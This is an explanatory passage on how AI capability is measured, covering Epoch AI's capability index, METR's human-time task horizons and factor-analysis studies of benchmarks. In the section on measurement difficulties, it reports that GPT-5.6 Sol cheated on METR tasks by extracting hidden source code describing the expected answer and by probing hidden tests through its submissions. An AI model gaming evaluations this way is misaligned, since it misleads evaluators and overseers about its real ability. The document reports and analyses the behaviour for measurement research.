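Two models that have no benchmark in common can still share a scale if other models link their benchmarks. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. Model P takes only the old one and scores 50%, so its capability equals the old benchmark's difficulty. Model Q takes both. It scores 88% on the old one, which puts it 20 points above that difficulty, since σ(0.1 × 20) = 0.88. It scores 50% on the new one, so the new benchmark is 20 points harder than the old. Model R takes only the new benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it 10 points above Q and therefore 30 points above P.

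In this example, Model Q is the only link between the new benchmark and the others. Without it, adding 100 points to both R's capability and the new benchmark's difficulty would leave every predicted score unchanged. In practice, the software estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from every available score, and many models act as links.

Even a complete set of links leaves two things undetermined. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes nothing. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties and halving all slopes changes nothing either:

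$$\frac{\alpha_b}{k}\big[(kC_m+\delta)-(kD_b+\delta)\big]=\alpha_b\,[C_m-D_b]$$

Whoever builds the scale therefore has to choose a shift $\delta$ and a stretch $k$. Fixing two points on the scale determines both, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index's zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Differences between scores are more meaningful, since Epoch AI describes the scale as linear and says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. This equal spacing depends on the logistic curve being the right shape. When the index's creators replaced it with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted about equally well in cross-validation, with an R-squared of 0.87 against 0.86 for the logistic curve. The choice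 of curve matters because different curves can space the same models differently.

### The 2025 paper and its trend

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Its authors were researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also funded it. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model has an unknown capability, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty and slope, which makes 255 unknowns. Fixing Winogrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1 leaves 253 to estimate.

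The capability scores were fitted by regularised least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual benchmark scores, plus a penalty that discourages extreme fitted values. Fitting takes a few seconds. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R-squared was 0.81, although models from different developers had recognisably different strengths.

On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers fitted the scores without using release dates, so they did not assume steady growth. They suggest interpreting the units by comparing them with the gap between two familiar models or by converting them to the length of task a model can finish.

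Ho and colleagues tested how much the trend depends on their choice of benchmarks and starting date. When they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median rate was 0.54, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. The starting date mattered more. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42. In that version, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, contrary to many users' impressions. They suggest that frequent releases in between may have made the later step feel smaller, and warn that their scores for the oldest models are unreliable.

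The rate may also have changed in April 2024. A line with one bend, fitted to the best models' scores, had a slope of 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 after. Ho and colleagues tested their method of finding such bends on artificial data. It usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also reported a change in 38% of the cases where there was none. The 2024 bend is therefore worth taking seriously, but this test alone can't establish it.

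Extending the trend for three years, to October 2028, adds about 1.65 units, or three times the increase from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The forecast assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue. A similar line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress came from better methods instead of more compute. Like Ruan and colleagues, they assumed that capability within a family rises with the logarithm of compute:

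$$C_m=k\ln(\text{compute}_m)+b$$

They estimated $k$ at 0.168, the average for three generations of Llama models. They credit the rest of the improvement, a rise in $b$ of 0.297 units a year, to better algorithms and data. Since $e^{0.297/0.168}$ is about 6, a developer could reach the same capability one year later with about a sixth of the compute. The estimate ranges from no saving to a fiftyfold one, mostly because the three generations gave such different values of $k$.

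### The current index

Epoch AI still uses the formula from the paper but has replaced the procedure that fits it.

| | Ho and colleagues | Epoch AI's current method |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting procedure | Regularised least squares | Bayesian estimation |
| Random variation in scores | No separate estimate for each benchmark | Beta distribution, with a separate spread for each benchmark |
| Minimum data for a model | Four benchmarks | Four scores between 10% and 90% |
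| Fixed points | Winogrande: difficulty 0, slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, GPT-5 150 |
| Uncertainty | The change that makes the fit 5% worse | 90% credible interval |

*Bayesian estimation* starts with a broad range of possible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, then gives more weight to combinations that make the observed scores likely. This produces a distribution of plausible capability values for each model. The average of that distribution is the model's ECI, and the 90% interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile.

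The *beta distribution* suits benchmark scores because it covers only the range between 0 and 1. Its average is the expected score $\mu$ from the logistic formula, and its standard deviation is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the spread of benchmark $b$ at an expected score of 50%. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.10, a score typically varies by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, but by only 4.4 around an expected 95%. The calculation cannot handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.001 and 0.999.

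The stricter minimum for including a model also makes sense, because four scores of 99% would show only that a model's ability far exceeds the difficulty of four easy tests, but not by how much. Models that qualify keep all their scores, including the extreme ones.

Epoch AI keeps adding benchmarks to its index. Its announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, reports nearly 40, and its *Overview* reports 41. *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a third-party summary, reports more than 50, so 41 may be out of date.

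In its early September 2026 edition, Epoch AI ranked Claude Fable 5 first with a score of 162.5 and an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1. The four models' intervals overlap almost completely, so their order is uncertain. The gaps between their scores may still be more certain than the intervals suggest, because each interval includes uncertainty about the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, and revising those difficulty estimates would move all four scores together.

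Epoch AI refits all its scores whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested the model. The difference between scores from two editions therefore combines real progress with the effects of refitting.

Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, to June 2026. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by 6 points a year from March 2023 to February 2025. These periods mostly don't overlap, so the difference also includes the effect of anything else that sped up progress after 2024.

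The trend of 0.55 units a year in the 2025 paper converts very roughly to 13 ECI points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in that paper and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a difference of 0.84 units that corresponds to 20 ECI points. This conversion only shows how the scales relate, because the two fits used different data, methods and periods.

### Thin links and new benchmarks

The 2025 paper covers 38 benchmarks and 179 models, and has scores for 19% of the 6,802 possible pairings. Some of those scores provide little help in placing benchmarks on a common scale. In the earlier edition, only five of the 147 models had results on both GSM8K and the OTIS Mock AIME, and all five scored at least 82% on the first and at most 7% on the second. Scores near the top of one benchmark's curve and the bottom of the other's provide little information about how far apart the two benchmarks are, so the scale depends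 on other benchmarks to connect them.

The current intervals are wider where data are sparse. The interval for OpenAI's o1, which lies between the two fixed points, is less than 3 points wide, while the one for Claude Fable 5 is more than 6 points wide. For StableLM-Tuned-Alpha 7B, a weak model from April 2023 with a score of 54, the interval runs from 33 to 72. Epoch AI gives priority to testing the strongest models, so its coverage of small ones is less complete.

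At the other end of the scale, difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks, which matter most for predicting the next few years. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, because hardly any model does well on them and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. If a model at ECI 150 scores 2% on a new test, a slope of 0.21 implies a difficulty of 169, while a slope of 0.08 implies 199. Other models' scores would help determine the slope, but if those are 1% and 3%, ordinary noise can hide the difference. The estimate becomes reliable only after models start to succeed, and refitting may then change the ECI scores of models that took the test early.

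The results also depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count almost double, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Item response theory in schools avoids this by using results on individual questions, but for many AI benchmarks only the total scores are public. Unlike a weighted average, the method does not require anyone to set weights by hand, but people still choose which benchmarks to include. Ho and colleagues believe their own selection leaned towards mathematics and reasoning.

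### Choosing the best result

Many models can run at several settings, such as with more or less reasoning before the answer. When a model had results from several settings, Ho and colleagues used the best one. Epoch AI's public index used to score each setting separately, but according to Aigazine's *Epoch AI Updates Capability Index with Stronger Benchmarking Method*, it now uses each model's strongest result across all settings.

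The earlier edition gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with up to 32,000 tokens of it. The September 2026 edition gives the model a single score of 146.9, which is 4.4 points above the higher of the two earlier scores. At 14 points a year, that rise equals almost four months of progress at the frontier. New benchmarks and refitting may account for part of the rise, so it doesn't measure the effect of selection alone. But anyone who compared an old score with a new one would see progress even though the model hadn't changed.

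Taking the best result is suitable for measuring what a model can do at its best, but it also rewards luck. If a model's true score is 60% at every setting and random variation has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five results will average 63.5%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, that 3.5-point increase is equivalent to nearly 2 ECI points, an advantage that a model tested at only one setting doesn't get. The best settings may also differ between benchmarks, in which case the combined score doesn't describe any single version of the model that someone could run.

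Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering results. It tries to reduce this bias by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, which include poor results as well as good ones. Developers can also train models for particular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to commercial ones than they are.

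Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by fitting the scores twice, once to nine recent benchmarks that leading developers had used in their publicity or papers, and once to ten that they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the paper's estimated rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences this large, so the result was not statistically significant. But with so few benchmarks the test could easily miss a real effect, and it would miss any training that improved scores on both groups.

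### Private versions

A company can apply the same formula to its own tests. Anthropic did so in its risk evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of third-party notes. According to a companion page, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and included about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

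Such a version lets the company test models before release, and rivals can't train for benchmarks they have never seen. But few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the two sets are only weakly linked, and according to the notes, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Setting the same two models at 130 and 150 on both indexes would not make them comparable, because a different mix of benchmarks can change every other model's score. A model that scores 155 on one index could be much stronger or weaker than a model that scores 155 on the other, and outsiders can't work out a conversion without the internal results.

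## Human task length as a capability measure

A score of 150 on Epoch AI's index means little to anyone who doesn't know other models' scores. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests AI models, uses a more familiar unit, human working time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

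### How METR measures a horizon

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours.

METR first pays people to do the tasks and times them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals with about five years' experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. If METR has no successful time for a task, a researcher estimates its length.

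METR then gives the model a scaffold and runs six independent rollouts of each task. Software marks every rollout as a success or failure, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.

The last step fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula, which can also be written without logarithms:

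$$p(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta[\ln h-\ln t]\big)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length for people, and $h$ and $\beta$ are constants for the model. Software picks the values that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large group of similar ones. When $t=h$, the formula gives 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. For any other success rate $p$, the horizon is

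$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model has $h$ = 2 hours and $\beta$ = 1. Its predicted success rate is 80% on half-hour tasks, 67% on one-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is half an hour. A model with the same $h$ but a flatter curve ($\beta$ = 0.5) has an 80% horizon of 7.5 minutes.

The formula closely resembles the one behind Epoch AI's index, with $\ln h$ as the model's capability and $\ln t$ as the difficulty. But Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR measures it by how long people take. This lets capability be expressed as a length of human working time, but the method depends on tasks getting harder for models in a regular way as they take people longer.

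### What an hour means

A manager can picture a two-hour task without knowing anything about benchmarks. Ratios of task lengths are also meaningful, unlike ratios of capability scores. A four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one. The scale covers models from GPT-2, which could handle tasks that take people about a second, to those that can do a day's work, so forecasters can fit one trend to seven years of models.

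The unit is the time a task takes a human, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model cannot lengthen its horizon by solving many short problems, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

METR thinks its human task times are probably too long for an expert at work, because the tasks are self-contained and the testers know less about them than an employee knows about her own project. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

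In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and its sample of human testers is very small and biased, and concludes that the measure tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His objection casts more doubt on the horizon lengths than on how fast they grow. If every task took a third less time than METR recorded, every horizon would be a third shorter, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that affects only long tasks would be more serious. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most long tasks have no measured human time, so a systematic error in the times assigned to them could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

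### Choosing a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and published new estimates for several starting dates. The last two columns below extend each new trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in that release. A working month is 167 hours.

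| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 32 months |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 21 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours | 14 months |

(METR didn't rerun the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old horizons in both columns.)

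The starting date alone changes the one-year forecast almost fivefold. The forecast also depends on the starting level. The original paper's trend reached tasks that take a human a working month in 2030, but the same doubling time reaches them in mid-2028 if the forecaster starts from Opus 4.5, which was well above that trend.

Forecasters should prefer the later starting dates if they think reasoning models permanently changed the pace of progress, and the longer record if they think these models gave a one-off boost. METR's data can't show which view is right, because the trend since 2024 is based on few models and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

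Part of the acceleration also came from the new tasks. They lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. This makes the trend line steeper without any change in the models. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

The human-time scale may exaggerate some of the growth. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The last GPT-4 version of 2023 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, so the models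 of 2024 had this easier range ahead of them. This can't explain all of the growth, because between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, both beyond that range, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months, a doubling time of less than four months.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how a forecast based on the slower trend soon looked too low. In mid-January 2026 she calculated that the long-run rate would give a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

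For that interval, the slowest trend in the table predicts about 7 hours and the fastest about 9.5. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was higher than both, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so this result alone isn't enough to distinguish between the trends.

### Too few long tasks

An evaluator can measure a model's ability precisely only if the suite contains tasks the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of those had measured human times. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55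 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

The human times are noisy too. METR's March analysis suggests that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, just as the top scorers on an exam include some who were lucky. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowers them by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

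A model's estimated horizon can depend heavily on which tasks are included. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a machine-learning research benchmark. METR found no sign of memorisation, and Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks.

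Surprisingly, failures on easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep logistic curve gives failures on very easy tasks almost no probability, so these failures make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve falls more slowly and crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain it. Until March 2026, METR also mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made its curves too shallow. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

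Cheating caused even larger differences in June. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a hidden set of tests. The estimated horizon depends on what happens to such rollouts:

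| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the rollout | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

When a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that's true. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for exploiting faults in the test. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

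METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but researchers can't use a measurement to test the trend if they relied on the trend to interpret it.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes appendices on how METR estimated task difficulty and on diagnostics for time horizons. Fithian had recommended reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, particularly once task suites include longer tasks.

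Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Longer tasks should raise the 16-hour ceiling, but their lengths are estimates, so the earlier doubts about untimed tasks also apply to them.

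### Success half the time

Claude Opus 4.6 can't be relied on to complete a day's work, even though its 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's March figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes on the same suite, roughly a tenth as long. The two horizons correspond to a slope $\beta$ of about 0.59. A curve with that slope predicts failure in about one in five attempts at one-hour tasks, one in three at four-hour tasks, and half at 12-hour tasks.

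Running the model again on a task it has failed doesn't always help. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell the first group from the second could rely on the model for some two-hour jobs, but the horizon doesn't identify those jobs.

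The tenfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is uncertain. METR fits a curve with only two constants to each model's results, so the 80% horizon isn't measured independently of the 50% horizon. Better performance on very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. Adjusting for noise in the human times gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a sixfold gap. Fitting other reasonable curves can double a recent model's 80% horizon.

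Some work is worth delegating to a model only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Opus 4.6's curve gives a 98% horizon of about one minute, but this figure reflects the curve more than the model's ability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in well under 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

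Doubling an agent's time horizon also does not halve the human work. METR pointed out in a January note that a better agent may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so that helping it takes longer each time. Real projects add other difficulties. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents had a 46% success rate on the company's research tasks of two to four hours.

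### From capability scores to hours

If a capability score could predict a model's horizon, forecasters could express it in hours without running METR's tasks. Ho and colleagues tried this with models that had both. They fitted a straight line from capability score $C$ to the logarithm of the 50% horizon, using a random 60% or so of the models, and tested it on the others. The R-squared was 0.85, and the conversion is

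$$\text{horizon}=e^{3.69C-4.58}$$

The paper doesn't state the unit, but only minutes make sense. GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives 181, and METR measured its horizon at 138 minutes on the old suite and 214 on the new one. The same check on other models shows how close the conversion gets:

| Model | Capability score | Converted horizon | METR, old suite | METR, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 min | 5 min | 4 min |
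| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min | 60 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 86 min | 101 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min | 214 min |

An R-squared of 0.85 on a logarithmic scale allows errors of a factor of two, as with Claude Opus 4, and it is that high partly because the models cover a wide range. The combined score did better than most of the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, whose median R-squared was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, had a negative R-squared, even though METR's own tasks are mostly about software. However, Ho and colleagues held out models at random, so the test mostly measures interpolation.

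Their main text says that the frontier's growth of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling time of around 5 months, while a footnote says about 4. The footnote is right:

$$\frac{12\ln 2}{3.69\times0.55}=4.1\text{ months}$$

The confidence interval for growth, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, corresponds to doubling times of 5 to 3.4 months.

Another of the paper's conversions doesn't match its formula. The paper projects a score of about 4.4 for October 2028 and converts this to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of continuous time or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Rounding may explain part of the difference, because adding 0.1 to the score lengthens the horizon by 45%. Small errors in a projected score therefore cause large errors in any forecast in hours.

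The formula applies to the paper's scale, not directly to Epoch AI's public index. Converting between the two scales with the models that fix the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, makes one doubling of the horizon equal to about 4.5 index points. Claude Fable 5's September score of 162.5 would then imply a horizon of roughly 21 hours, beyond the range where METR trusted its suite before November. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from the index greatly overstate the length of research tasks AI can complete in practice.

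## Whether benchmarks measure one capability or several

A single capability score makes sense only if models that do well on one kind of task also tend to do well on others, and they usually do. When Epoch AI compared more than a dozen benchmarks in pairs, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

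Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, and developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but forecasts should differ, because in a contingent world performance on a task that no developer has trained for may lag far behind the general trend.

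The choice between these explanations bears on *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators don't measure capability directly but infer it from scores, using a theory of capability that they usually leave unstated. Averaging scores treats every question as equally informative, but item response theory doesn't, so it may give different ability estimates to two models that have the same accuracy but failed different questions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* similarly objects that Epoch AI's index measures a propensity to score highly on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not identical with it.

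### How factor analysis works

Psychologists developed factor analysis to study human abilities. A *factor* is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from the way scores on different tests rise and fall together. Suppose each benchmark's scores are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With one factor, the score of model $m$ on benchmark $j$ is

$$z_{mj}=\lambda_j f_m+\varepsilon_{mj}$$

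Here $f_m$ is the model's value on the factor, and $\lambda_j$ is the benchmark's *loading*, which sets how strongly the factor affects scores on that benchmark. The remainder, $\varepsilon_{mj}$, is specific to the benchmark.

If these remainders are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations. If the first and third benchmarks correlate at 0.85 instead of 0.63, something else must connect them (perhaps both involve programming), and researchers may need a second factor.

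Adding factors always improves the fit, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. Many rules use *eigenvalues*, which measure how much of the variation each successive component accounts for, in units of one benchmark, so the eigenvalues for 12 benchmarks add up to 12. *Kaiser's rule* keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a factor accounts for more variation than an average benchmark. *Parallel analysis* is usually stricter. Researchers generate many tables of random numbers with the same dimensions as the real data, and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the eigenvalues at the same rank in the random tables.

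Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, can keep many spurious factors when a study has few models and many tests. In a table of pure noise with 60 models and 44 tests, it would keep about 18. Real data would produce fewer, because a strong first factor leaves less variation for the rest.

### One factor, three or eight

Studies disagree about the number of factors. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one general factor and a narrower one. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight.

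| | Models | Tests | Rule for the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then a check of fit | One general, one narrower |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method, which weighs fit against simplicity | Three |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a target of 85% of variance | Eight |

Ilić and Gignac expected to find four abilities like those psychologists find in people, but a model with that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but that model fitted poorly, with a fit index of 0.81 when it should reach 0.95. They settled on a general factor that accounts for 66% of the variance, plus a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. They also had to allow for extra correlation within three pairs of tests, including two history exams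 whose scores correlated at 0.97.

The average correlation between their tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities. Part of the gap may come from the choice of tests, because nine of the twelve used questions from MMLU. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a single factor, which explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks published by Artificial Analysis. It treats this factor as evidence of general capability, but also as a limitation of current evaluation, because many of the benchmarks seem to measure the same thing.

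Burnell and colleagues' three factors correspond to comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The factor model fitted poorly, as they expected with only 29 language models, but a Bayesian analysis better suited to small samples also produced three factors. The language-modelling factor comes mainly from tests scored in bits per byte, so it is close to the loss that forecasters have relied on. Its correlation with the reasoning factor was only 0.22. Models with *instruction tuning* (training to follow requests) tended to have higher reasoning values (a correlation of 0.44) and lower language-modelling values (−0.50). Only eight of the 29 models had this training, and those eight may have differed in other ways, so the cause is uncertain. But if instruction tuning can improve reasoning while worsening text prediction, no single score can represent both.

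Maimon and colleagues' larger count reflects a wider range of tests as well as a more permissive rule. Their eight factors include comprehension of long documents, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. A study whose tests come mostly from academic exams could not find a separate ability in social judgement, whatever rule it used. Maimon and colleagues say that eight is not the only correct number, but they show that a single ranking can hide differences between models. Two models have nearly identical ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but quite different profiles across the eight factors.

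*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied several rules for choosing the number of factors to the same data from 12 benchmarks, which isolates the effect of the rule. Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule both kept one factor, while the Bayesian information criterion, which compares how well models with different numbers of factors fit, selected four.

### How size and date can pass for ability

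In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that factor analysis can lead researchers to mistake the effect of model size for general capability, because size makes nearly any two benchmarks correlate. Suppose two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of model size and nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A researcher who has only the scores will find a factor with a loading of 0.8 on both benchmarks and may call it general capability, although it reflects only model size.

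One test is to predict each benchmark score from model size, subtract the prediction, and see whether the remainders still correlate across benchmarks. If size explained all the agreement between benchmarks, the average correlation would fall to about zero. According to Zhu's account of the thesis, it fell from 0.64 to 0.48 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for open-weight models. Most of the agreement therefore remains after accounting for size.

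In Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, size influences several capabilities, which in turn determine the scores, and the model allows for measurement error. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor models and removed the dominant factor that had served as a proxy for size. It also predicted held-out tasks more accurately than the method of Ruan and colleagues.

Adjusting for model size can remove real gains in ability from the scores, because making a model larger may improve it at nearly everything. The adjusted scores show whether benchmarks still agree among models of the same size, which is useful for choosing between similar models. Forecasters who track the frontier want scores that include the gains from scale.

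### A structural test and a predictive test

Zhu examined whether *economic benchmarks*, which imitate paid professional work or tasks done with tools, measure anything that a general score misses. Developers seldom publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead of size. Few benchmark creators run such checks. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues (2025), in which 53.4% had some evidence of construct validity.

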